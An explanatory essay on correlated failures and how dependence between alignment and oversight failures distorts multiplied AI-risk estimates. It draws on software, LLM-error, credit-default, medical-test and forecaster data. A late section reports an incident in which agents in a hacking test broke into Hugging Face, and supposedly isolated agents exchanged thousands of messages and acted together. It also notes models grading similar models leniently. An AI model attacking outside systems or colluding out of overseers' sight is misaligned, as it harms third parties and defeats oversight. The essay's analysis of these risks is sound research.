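The programs fail independently on each input, but the rate at which two of them fail together is still higher than the square of the average failure rate, unless every input is equally difficult. This is a special case of the law of total covariance, in which both steps have the same failure probability and there is no residual dependence.

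In the data from the 27 programs, two versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million on average, while multiplying their failure rates gives 0.4 in a million. For difficulty to explain the whole gap, the standard deviation of difficulty, t, would have to be about 0.0035, five times its average. That could happen if nearly all inputs were trivial and a few were much harder.

When the model is applied to AI risk, each input becomes one fully described future, and the two programs become two failure steps. The average of t is a step's overall probability of failing, and the variance of t is the between-world dependence. If the model held and the estimator could describe each future in enough detail, multiplying the steps' failure probabilities within each future would be correct.

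Failures in the model are independent at a fixed difficulty because each program is a separate draw from the population of possible programs, so only the input connects them. Suppose the second programmer copies the first half the time. On an input where each program fails with probability t = 0.2, both then fail with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12, compared with 0.04 for separate draws, so the failures are correlated even though the difficulty is fixed exactly. A single company that handles both alignment and oversight could have the same effect.

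### A band of difficulty is too wide

A world type such as "alignment is hard" covers a band of difficulties. Suppose that within such a band half the inputs have t = 0.2 and the other half have t = 0.6. The average is 0.4, so multiplying gives a joint failure probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The correct figure is

(0.2² + 0.6²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.20.

The difference of 0.04 is the variance of t within the band. If one program fails, the input is more likely to have come from the difficult half, which raises the chance that the other fails from 0.4 to 0.5. The error is proportionally larger with four programs, where the chance that all of them fail is 0.066 but multiplying their separate failure rates gives 0.026.

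Narrower bands reduce the error quickly. If t is spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, its variance is only 0.0033 and the joint probability is 0.163. But a band with a low average isn't necessarily narrow. Suppose t is 0.1 on a tenth of the inputs and zero on the rest. The average is only 0.01, but two programs fail together with probability 0.001, ten times the product of their failure rates.

A better measure of difficulty removes this kind of correlation within a band, but not correlation that comes from another common cause.

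### When different methods do better than independence

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, t₁(x) and t₂(x), and the joint failure rate becomes

P(both fail) = (average of t₁) × (average of t₂) + covariance of t₁ and t₂.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose programs written by one method fail with probability 0.5 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the other half, and programs written by the other method have the opposite pattern. Each fails 30% of the time, so if their failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But the joint probability on every input is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is lower because each method does well on the inputs where the other does badly.

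Alignment and oversight are different tasks, so this version of the model suits them better than one with a single difficulty function. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies it to AI models that write software and others that check it, and states that the covariance can't be negative if both chances of failure rise with the same underlying difficulty. Early deception would plausibly make both alignment and oversight harder. But if alignment is hard because training produces erratic systems that misbehave openly, oversight might be easier than usual. An estimator who puts both kinds of future in one "hard" world type leaves the covariance between alignment failure and oversight failure inside that type.

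Different methods can also become more alike over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which Littlewood co-wrote, studies what happens when programmers keep debugging their versions of a program. Testing makes each version more reliable, but it may also make the versions less diverse.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original launch-interceptor specification to AI systems that write software. They combined 23 language models, in five agent systems, with three programming languages to produce 69 candidate programs. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

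More than half of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the overlap came from two of the specification's 15 conditions. Both test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle passing through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

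The published counts fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. On those inputs t, the share of versions that fail, is 18/48, or 0.375, and elsewhere it is close to zero. Eckhardt and Lee's formula reproduces the joint failures, but it is bound to, because t was calculated from the same programs. The value of 0.375 would be the same whether the 18 programs separately got a tricky piece of geometry wrong or reproduced one wrong solution from their models' training data.

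Comparing different pairs of programs on the same inputs is more informative, because the inputs are then equally difficult for every pair. Ron and colleagues calculated correlations for pairs in which both programs failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) when the same agent system had produced both, and in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) when different systems had. This is evidence that a shared agent system adds some dependence, but it is weak because many of the pairs involve the same few programs.

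Majority voting again reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs for one version to 131 for three. But when two of the three shared the circle mistake, voting couldn't correct it.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Studies of question answering cover many more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions). They measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

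| Leaderboard | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 12.7% | 42.3% |

Looking only at errors prevents accurate models from appearing similar just because both are usually right, but it doesn't adjust for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. If one wrong option on a Helm question accounts for 70% of the errors and the other two account for 15% each, two models that choose independently will agree on 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% of their joint errors. Tempting wrong answers could therefore explain much of the 60% agreement. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the probability that they fail together. It is more relevant when one model checks another's work, because a checker that makes the same mistake will approve the answer.

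Some of the agreement seems to come from what the models have in common. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy and other features, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. These effects are modest, but they support the idea that a single supplier can be a common cause of failure. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

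The same paper shows why it matters to separate error from difficulty. In a simulation, up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. With random rankings, only 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20 firms, but about 20% were. Some of them may have been rejected because of an error the models shared, but others were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible method would reject, and the 20% figure doesn't separate the two groups.

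### Attempts to control for accuracy and difficulty

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They designed a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

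The measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability a model gives each option. A score of zero means the models agree no more than they would if they were independent, and one is the maximum. Among models from different developers, similarity rose with capability.

A similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy can still reflect question difficulty. Suppose half of all questions are hard, and two models answer every easy question correctly and, independently of each other, half the hard ones. Each is 75% accurate. With two options per question, independent models of that accuracy would agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. These two agree on all the easy questions and half the hard ones, or 75% overall, so their similarity is 0.125 / 0.375 = 0.33, entirely because of question difficulty.

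Goel and colleagues sorted the questions by the share of models that answered them correctly. Similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. They conclude that difficulty isn't a significant reason why similarity rises with capability. They don't claim that difficulty has no effect on whether models fail together, and the questions within each group still vary in difficulty.

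Measuring difficulty by the models' own failures can also hide correlation between those failures. If we test three models and keep only the questions that exactly one of them misses, no two models fail together on those questions, however strongly their failures are correlated overall. More generally, if every question in a group has the same number of failures, the average covariance between models in the group can't be positive, because the total number of failures doesn't vary. Broader groups weaken this effect but bring back variation in difficulty within each group. A better method rates each question by the failures of models other than the pair under study, although those models may share the pair's blind spots.

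In the same paper, Goel and colleagues compared pairs of models on a fixed set of questions before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. Similarity rose from 0.04 to 0.17 for Falcon and Llama models of similar size, and from 0.02 to 0.16 for Falcon and Mistral models. Goel and colleagues suspect that the developers used similar instruction data. But instruction training can also make models more confident, which raises this measure when two models already prefer the same answers. The increase may therefore not all come from shared mistakes.

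Nine models also graded other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Each gave higher grades to models more similar to itself, even after adjustment for accuracy. This is direct evidence that a system's errors are linked to its overseer's, although the experiment used exam questions rather than attempts to escape control.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the correlation between AI judges, depending on the measure, and so could not identify difficulty's share. These experiments don't give forecasters a standard correction for the dependence that remains after they sort futures by difficulty.

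### Repeated tasks and a single catastrophe

All these studies count failures over thousands or millions of tasks, but the steps to an AI catastrophe happen at most once. Even if everyone later agreed that the world had been an "easy" one, we could not tell from a single failure of alignment followed by a failure of oversight whether the second had been likely given the first.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even for software, which can be tested repeatedly, experiments can't justify the independence assumption when failures have to be extremely rare. Suppose two programs each fail on one in 100,000 inputs. If their failures are independent, they fail together on one in ten billion. If dependence makes joint failure 100 times as common, a million tests will still probably find no joint failures.

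The experiments also leave out any effect of one failure on the next. A failure in one of the 27 programs didn't change the input to the others or make them more likely to fail. But when alignment fails, oversight faces a system that may be trying to defeat it, and a test in which separate programs answer the same questions can't measure that effect.

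## Records of real failures in finance, medicine and AI testing

One company's bankruptcy can help cause another's, whereas a fault in one of the 27 programs had no effect on the other 26. Companies also fail together because they share conditions, such as a recession. Economists have decades of records of these conditions and of defaults (failures to pay a debt on time), so they can test whether defaults are independent once the conditions are held fixed.

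### Defaults under the same economic conditions

In *Common Failings*, Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) ran this test on 2,770 non-financial US companies, 495 of which defaulted between 1979 and 2004. For each company and month, they estimated a default intensity, which is the expected rate of default given four conditions: the company's stock return over the past year, its "distance to default" (a measure of how far its assets exceed its debts), the interest rate on three-month government debt, and the past year's return on the S&P 500 stock index. These observed conditions correspond to the world type, and each company's default corresponds to a failure step.

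A recession raises many companies' default intensities at once, so a cluster of defaults in a recession doesn't show that anything else links them. To allow for this, Das and colleagues added up the intensities of all the companies and divided the years into periods with the same expected number of defaults. The periods are therefore shorter in bad times. If the defaults are conditionally independent, the number per period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

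| Expected defaults per period | Number of periods | Variance if independent | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 116 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 77 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 58 | 8.0 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 46 | 10.0 | 20.1 |

A standard statistical test rejected independence for every length of period. The excess also grew with length, as it would if a slowly changing condition had been left out. The worst quarter of the longest periods averaged 16.1 defaults, compared with 13.7 in simulations with independent defaults.

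Adjusting for the four conditions nevertheless removed most of the original clustering. Das and colleagues compared the variance of the time between successive defaults before and after the adjustment, holding the average gap equal. The variance was 4.15 before and 1.17 after, and it would be 0.89 if defaults were independent. The observed conditions therefore account for about nine-tenths of the excess variance, and residual dependence accounts for the other tenth.

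Very small correlations can have a large effect when there are many companies. With 1,500 companies, an average correlation of 0.0007 between pairs doubles the variance of the total number of defaults. A doom estimate has only a few steps. If there are four and each has a 10% chance of failing, then by the common-cause formula the same correlation would raise the chance of all four failing from 0.0001 to 0.00017, which is still tiny. The default records are good evidence that dependence can remain after careful conditioning, but they don't show how large it is between alignment and oversight.

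The rejection also has two possible explanations, as Das and colleagues acknowledge. Defaults may be dependent given the true intensities, or the estimated intensities may be wrong because the model leaves out a condition that affects many companies. They added industrial production growth to the model, which helped predict defaults, but the tests still rejected independence.

### A shared condition that nobody observed

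Two years later, in *Frailty Correlated Default*, Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009) added a hidden factor to the model to represent the missing condition without identifying it. This factor, called frailty, drifts over time and raises or lowers the default intensity of all companies together. They estimated its level using Bayes' rule. When more companies default than the observed conditions predict, the hidden factor is probably high, so the estimated risk of the surviving companies goes up. They estimated that the factor's effect on default intensities was about three times as large in 2001 as in 1995.

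Duffie and colleagues then calculated how many of the 1,813 companies active in their data in January 1998 might default over the next five years. They compared three versions of the model in which each company's probability of default is the same across versions, and only how much of the hidden factor the companies share differs.

| Hidden factor | 95th percentile of defaults | 99th percentile of defaults |
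|---|---|---|
| Separate for each company | 144 | 150 |
| Same level in 1998, separate changes afterwards | 180 | 204 |
| Shared throughout | 216 | 265 |

In the end, 195 companies defaulted. The first version gives that outcome practically no chance, while the third puts it just below the 91st percentile. Nobody could have chosen between the versions by checking the companies one at a time. Adding the hidden factor also barely changed how well the model ranked individual companies by risk.

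The middle row separates two sources of dependence. Nearly half of the rise from 150 to 265 comes from uncertainty about the hidden factor's level in 1998, and the rest comes from later shared shocks. World types that describe only present conditions can account for only the first source, at best. A race between AI companies that starts years later would be an example of the second.

Duffie and colleagues argue that forecasters can't expect to list every shared condition in advance. Their example is the collapse in subprime mortgages, on which financial institutions had reported losses of about $800 billion when the paper appeared. Most models of mortgage defaults had left out how honestly borrowers and brokers documented borrowers' finances. Adding that condition afterwards would not protect against an extreme loss caused by a different omission.

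The hidden factor has no economic interpretation, and even 496 defaults were too few to determine how quickly its effects fade. When Duffie and colleagues allowed for uncertainty about that speed and the factor's volatility, the 99th percentile rose from 265 to 275.

### Other conditions, another verdict

Lando and Nielsen (2010), in *Correlation in corporate defaults*, applied the test from *Common Failings* to nearly the same defaults, but with different explanatory variables, and could no longer reject independence. Nielsen (2011), in *Essays on Correlation Modelling*, includes a longer version of the study, which covers 2,557 companies and 370 defaults from 1982 to 2005. The new model replaces the short-term interest rate with the gap between long-term and short-term rates and the growth of industrial production. It also adds each company's size, its readily available funds relative to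 bills due soon, and the share of its debt that is short-term.

Nine tests, each run at six period lengths, gave 54 results. With the four original conditions, 30 of them rejected independence at the 5% level. With the eight new conditions, one did, fewer than the two or three expected by chance.

In *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, Kramer and Löffler estimated the intensities out of sample, much as a bank would have had to at the time. This provides some reassurance that the new conditions' good fit is not just a result of Lando and Nielsen choosing them after seeing the defaults. Kramer and Löffler also modelled patterns within each month, which exist because many defaults fall on the 1st or the 15th, when interest on many bonds is due.

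Failing to reject independence doesn't prove it, particularly with only 370 defaults. Duffie and colleagues had also tried company size and industrial production and found them at best marginally useful, so economists could still disagree about whether a hidden factor is necessary. But these studies do show that residual dependence is relative to the conditions chosen, since nearly the same defaults look dependent given one set and independent given another. An estimator who finds that alignment and oversight fail together in "easy" worlds may therefore have defined "easy" poorly, and a better definition might remove the dependence. Lando and Nielsen could check their conditions against hundreds of defaults, but an estimator of AI doom can't check a definition this way because there have been no catastrophes.

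### Contagion through the conditions themselves

Passing the test doesn't rule out contagion, in which one default makes another more likely. Nielsen shows this with a simulation of 2,000 companies over 24 years. Half start with an A rating and half with a B, and B-rated companies default ten times as often. Whenever a B-rated company defaults, 1% of the A-rated companies drop to B. Defaults therefore cause more defaults, yet none of the tests rejected independence, because they condition on each company's current rating, which already reflects earlier defaults.

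Most mixture estimates can't absorb contagion in this way, because the estimator fixes the world type at the start. If an alignment failure damages oversight, the effect remains as residual dependence. So even if a finding of conditional independence in the default records were correct, it would not carry over to fixed world types.

Nielsen also tested for contagion directly, by letting each default temporarily raise the intensities of all the other companies. This added no explanatory power to either set of conditions. Explanations of individual defaults in the records of Moody's, the credit-rating agency, almost never mention another company outside the same corporate family. A possible exception is Penn Central, a railway that went bankrupt in June 1970. It stopped paying fees to the Lehigh Valley Railroad, which declared bankruptcy three days later. But Penn Central was the Lehigh Valley's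 majority shareholder, so it is debatable whether these were two separate failures.

There was some evidence of contagion through the conditions. Downgrades became more frequent after defaults, although rating agencies may just have become stricter. Defaults also seemed to affect other companies' distance to default, but not their readily available funds.

### Medical tests without a definitive diagnosis

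Economists know which companies defaulted, but medical researchers often have to evaluate a test without knowing who is ill, because no perfectly accurate test exists. They can use latent class analysis, which involves giving the same people several imperfect tests and inferring from the pattern of agreement how common the disease is and how often each test is wrong. The simplest form of this method assumes that the tests' errors are independent of one another among the sick and also among the healthy. Disease status corresponds to the world type, and test errors correspond to failure steps.

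Severity can break this assumption. A heavy parasitic infection is easier to detect than a light one, and this may be true even for two quite different tests. If one test misses an infection, the infection is probably light, so the other test is more likely to miss it too. The category "sick" covers a range of cases, as "hard alignment" does.

For example, suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 people are sick, half of them severely and half mildly. Two tests each detect 95% of severe cases and 55% of mild ones. Their errors are independent within each level of severity, and neither gives false positives. Each test detects 1,500 of the sick people, both detect 1,205, and both miss 205.

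Suppose a researcher sees only the results, knows that there are no false positives and assumes the tests are independent. The first test found 1,205 of the 1,500 people whom the second test found, so the researcher estimates that the first test detects 80% of sick people. It found 1,500 people, which implies that about 1,867 are sick. At least one test found 1,795 of them, which leaves an estimated 72 whom both missed. In fact, each test detects 75% of sick people, and both missed 205. The error in each test's estimated accuracy is modest, but the estimate of the number missed by both is too low by a factor of almost three.

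Vacek warned in 1985 that when tests have positively correlated errors, assuming independence makes them look more accurate than they are. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, also studied the effects of dependent errors. Adding a third test doesn't necessarily help. If the first two share errors, they will tend to agree with each other against the third, and the calculation will underestimate the third test's accuracy. Judging AI monitors by their agreement could lead to the same mistake. If two monitors from the same model family made the same errors, an independent monitor that caught those errors would seem unreliable.

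### Two explanations of the same results

The researcher in the example cannot discover the mistake from the test results. Both tests are positive for 1,205 people, only the first for 295, only the second for 295, and neither for 8,205. An independent model with 1,867 sick people fits these four counts exactly, and so does the true model with 2,000 sick people and two levels of severity.

Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that allowing for dependence between tests doesn't always prevent bias. A model that assumes the wrong kind of dependence can still give biased estimates of the tests' accuracy and of how common the disease is. With only a few tests, the usual measures of fit may not distinguish between models that give different estimates.

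Three tests produce eight patterns of results, and the proportions must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The model that assumes conditional independence also has seven unknowns, which are how common the disease is and two error rates for each test, so no data are left over to check that assumption. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives explicit formulas for this case and concludes that they "clearly have no basis when [conditional independence] fails".

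People who estimate AI risk face a similar problem. Suppose safety teams could measure how often alignment checks and monitors agree in ordinary use. Two people could accept all those figures and still disagree about how often both miss a dangerous system, because a system that both miss looks the same as a safe one.

According to a National Institutes of Health summary, a follow-up paper by Albert and Dodd found that estimates hardly depend on the assumed form of dependence once researchers know the true status of even a small percentage of patients. In the example, definitively diagnosing a random tenth of the 8,205 people with two negative results would reveal about 20 sick people if severity matters and about 7 if the tests are independent. The closest equivalent in AI safety would be to plant known faults in systems and count how many get past both safeguards, although planted faults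 may be easier to find than natural ones.

*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found in simulations that ignoring dependence generally causes little bias, even when a condition such as severity has a moderate effect on both tests. *Biomarker accuracy estimation allowing for conditional dependence* also found, in real data that included data on Alzheimer's disease, that some tests were dependent but that assuming independence made no marked difference to their estimated accuracy.

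These findings are about the accuracy of single tests, and estimates of joint failure are more sensitive to dependence between tests. If the two tests in the example each detect 85% of severe cases and 65% of mild ones, their detection rate is still 75%, and the independent model puts it at 76%, a negligible bias. But the same model estimates that both tests miss 110 sick people, when the true number is 145. An estimate of AI doom built from a chain of premises depends entirely on this kind of joint probability.

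### Shared testers and communicating agents

In 2026, several AI companies had security incidents while testing their own models. The incidents at Meta and Google, reported by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September, both arose in tests run by the same outside firm, Irregular. An estimator who treats each company's testing as a separate safeguard would miss this connection.

The two incidents should not count as two independent observations of how often testing goes wrong, because they involved the same tester. This does not prove that they shared a fault, and their immediate causes may have differed. Using one specialist firm can also make each test better than the companies could manage alone.

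A third incident involved a single company's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

METR found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. This is better evidence that their decisions were dependent than the number that joined, because the total would also have been close to 700 if each of the 1,200 agents had joined independently with a probability of 58%. A safety plan that relied on some of those agents to report the others would have provided far less protection than one with the same number of independent agents.

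Futures with the same alignment difficulty or the same political will can still differ in their reliance on a single supplier, their use of a shared tester, and the communication between their agents.

The three incidents cannot be used to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, or even the correlation between safeguards. Estimating the correlation requires counting the tests in which one safeguard failed and another held. Those tests are less likely to make the news, so a collection of publicised incidents contains too many cases in which several safeguards failed together. The tests were also artificial in some ways, because OpenAI had asked its agents to attempt hacking tasks, though not to attack Hugging Face.

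## What forecasters' probabilities show about dependence

Nobody has counted how often alignment and oversight fail together, so people who estimate the probability of AI doom have to rely on judgement. Several groups of forecasters have published a probability for every step of the same premise chain. One analyst took their numbers as a sign that multiplying the steps' probabilities gives too low an answer. Another used similar numbers to argue that the risk is probably lower than most forecasters think.

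### Six premises and their reviewers

The six-premise chain mentioned earlier comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The chain covers the years up to 2070, and the probability of each premise is conditional on all the earlier ones. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events.

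| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an acceptable cost, highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
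| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith had raised his own overall estimate to more than 10% by May 2022. The superforecasters' overall estimate for all six premises was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. This gap could arise without a mistake, because multiplying a group's median answers can give a different result from multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median.

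Open Philanthropy also asked about a dozen reviewers, including philosophers and AI researchers, for their own probabilities. In 2023 an analyst converted these to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and calculated the correlation between the reviewers' answers for each pair of premises. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive, so reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. If each correlation independently had an equal chance of being positive or negative, at least 13 would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

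The analyst put almost no trust in this test, partly because the 15 correlations are not independent. With only two reviewers, each independently equally likely to give the higher answer on any premise, there is a 1/32 chance that one of them is higher on all six, which would make all 15 correlations positive. If the correlations were independent and each equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of that result would be only 1 in 32,768. The distortion is smaller with more reviewers, but 0.4% still overstates the strength of the evidence.

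The analyst also left out one anonymous reviewer and had to split two combined figures of 95% from Nate Soares evenly among five premises. This gave Soares high numbers on all five, which tends to make the correlations positive. The analyst wondered whether the result would have gone into the post if it had been the opposite.

The analyst attributes this to people judging many steps by the same general beliefs. Someone who expects sudden changes in technology will probably think both that alignment is hard and that a misaligned system could take over quickly. Someone who thinks incentives usually defeat caution will expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them carelessly. When these people suppose that an earlier step turned out differently than they expected, they change their view of that step but not the general belief behind it, so they update too little on the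 later steps, which is one part of the multiple-stage fallacy.

After a surprise, forecasters should also give more weight to other people's forecasts. Suppose an investor bets against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on successive days and loses each time. On the fourth day, the investor should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reason for that bet is unrelated to the earlier ones. An optimist who supposes that the first three steps to catastrophe have happened should likewise give more weight to the pessimists who predicted them. This is difficult because the optimist may not know how the pessimists reached their predictions.

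The explanation is plausible, but positive correlations among reviewers don't show that any of them updated too little.

### Correlation across people and dependence between steps

A correlation across people means that those who rate one step as likely tend to rate another as likely too. Dependence between steps means that one person's probability for a step changes depending on whether another step happens. Either can exist without the other, as these six imaginary forecasters show.

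| Forecaster | First step fails | Second fails if the first failed | Second fails if the first held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cara | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Dan | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Eva | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Finn | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Ann and Ben each treat the steps as independent, even though the first two columns are perfectly correlated between them. Among the other four, those columns are uncorrelated, because people who give the first step 0.6 are no more likely than the others to give the second step 0.9, but all four think the steps are strongly dependent. Cara, for example, believes the second step fails 34% of the time overall. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.34 would give about 0.14 for both steps failing, but her beliefs imply 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

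Carlsmith's reviewers supplied numbers like those in the first two columns. Detecting dependence requires the third column, and correlations among the reviewers' numbers can't replace it.

The reviewers' disagreement might also be about which world type we live in. Suppose two reviewers agree that each of two steps fails with probability 0.9 in hard worlds and 0.1 in easy ones, independently within each type. One gives hard worlds a weight of 0.2 and the other a weight of 0.8. The first reviewer will then give a probability of 0.26 that the first step fails and 0.65 that the second fails if the first does. The other reviewer will give 0.74 and 0.88. Across reviewers, the answers for the two steps are positively correlated, although both reviewers think there is no residual dependence. A mixture estimate that sorts worlds by difficulty would already account for all of this correlation.

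### Shuffling the forecasters' answers

Froolow's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an entry in an essay competition, uses forecasters' numbers to argue that the risk is low. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's chain, but they assumed that somebody invents artificial general intelligence, set no deadline, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI.

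Froolow then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humanity has seen no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's answer to the second, and so on through all six. It multiplies the six numbers to make one synthetic forecast, and repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the synthetic forecasts put the risk below 3%, and about 5% put it at 50% or more. Froolow concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

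Independent sampling produces many low-risk worlds because one low probability makes the product low, and high probabilities can't make up for it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise that.

The sampling also spreads a few people's low answers across many forecasts. Ten of the 42 respondents (24%) gave at least one answer below 10%. Together they gave 19 such answers, about 7.5% of the total if everyone answered all six questions. When the computer draws each answer separately, at least 37% of the synthetic forecasts should contain a low answer. Three respondents gave three or more low answers each, but we would expect at most about 0.3 such respondents if low answers were scattered at random.

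One critic of the essay objected that some people are more optimistic than others about every step. The critic imagined one person who gives each of the six steps a 10% chance and another who gives each 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%. Someone who gives each person an even chance of being right should put the risk at 47%. If the computer shuffles their answers, each step averages 0.545, and the average product is 0.545⁶, or 2.6%.

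Positively correlated answers raise the average product, just as step probabilities do when they rise and fall together across world types. Independent sampling removes that correlation and so underestimates the average risk. Froolow later calculated the size of this error in the survey by multiplying each respondent's own answers instead of mixing answers from different people.

| Answers used | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
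|---|---|---|
| Survey, each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Survey, answers shuffled | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Critic's two people, answers kept together | 47% | 0.4% |
| Critic's two people, answers shuffled | 2.6% | 0.1% |

Keeping each respondent's answers together gives a mixture estimate with 42 equally weighted world types, one for each respondent's view. Shuffling the answers is equivalent to averaging each step's probability over those world types before multiplying. The difference between 17.3% and 9.65% is therefore mostly between-world dependence, although missing answers may account for some of it.

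Froolow accepted that correlation was the strongest objection to the method but did not think it was fatal. In the survey, the correlation seemed to be mostly between the alignment step and the others, and merging related steps until only four remained barely changed the geometric mean. Froolow judged that shuffling might lower the result by about half. Since people are uncertain about AI risk by a factor of ten or more, an error of that size would still leave many low-risk worlds.

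That reply supports the claim that forecasters' views vary widely, but it is a less convincing defence of the low headline figure. Another commenter suggested that shuffling might be reasonable if the correlation came from errors of reasoning instead of the structure of the problem. That would be true only if each answer were wrong for a separate reason, and a general tendency towards optimism that misled someone would probably have affected all six answers.

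### The 1.6% headline

The essay's headline risk of 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, Froolow converted each synthetic forecast to odds, averaged the logarithms of the odds, and converted the result back to a probability. This method gives very low forecasts much more influence than an ordinary average does.

Critics objected that this is the wrong average if the synthetic forecasts describe worlds we might live in. Suppose a catastrophe occurs only if a fair coin and a biased coin both land heads. The biased coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 2% or 98%. The risk is then 1% or 49%, so the overall probability is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. The essay's own results show the same problem, because if 5% of the worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the total, already more than 1.6%.

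Froolow replied that there are good reasons to use the geometric mean of odds for combining different forecasters' opinions, and that it has performed well in tests. Froolow added that the ordinary average was defensible and that the spread of possible risks mattered more than either. The first point may be right for combining several opinions about one event. But the essay describes its synthetic forecasts as possible worlds, so the law of total probability requires the ordinary average.

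A geometric mean is also a poor tool for studying dependence. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the geometric mean of the products is the same however the computer matches one person's answers with another's. The geometric mean of the odds responds a little, rising from 1.6% to 2.3% in the survey, while the ordinary average rises from 9.65% to 17.3%. A few extreme answers have more effect than the correlation does. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenths of answers to each question, the headline estimate rose to roughly 7%.

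The survey also asked for the total risk directly, and the average answer was 23.2%. Froolow compared this with 18.7%, the product of the average answers to the six questions, and concluded that people's answers were fairly consistent. But when each person's own six answers are multiplied, the same kind of average is only 2.3%, a tenth of the direct figure. Some respondents may have had in mind catastrophes that bypass the six steps, and a few very small products pull the average down. Others may not have fully assumed that the earlier steps had happened. Comparing each person's product with their own direct estimate gives better evidence of that failure than the 13 positive correlations do, but it still can't distinguish the failure from the other explanations.

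### Fewer premises

One response to these problems is to put the argument into very few premises or forecast the conclusion directly, but Carlsmith replies that this can hide how many things have to go wrong. He adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. Some forecasters divide questions into steps because they think people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen.

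As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises. He gave a 65% chance that the systems become feasible, a 35% chance that safe ones are then much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and a 20% chance that the unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to his original 5.1%. He had tried to make the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in six premises, so their agreement is little evidence that either is right.

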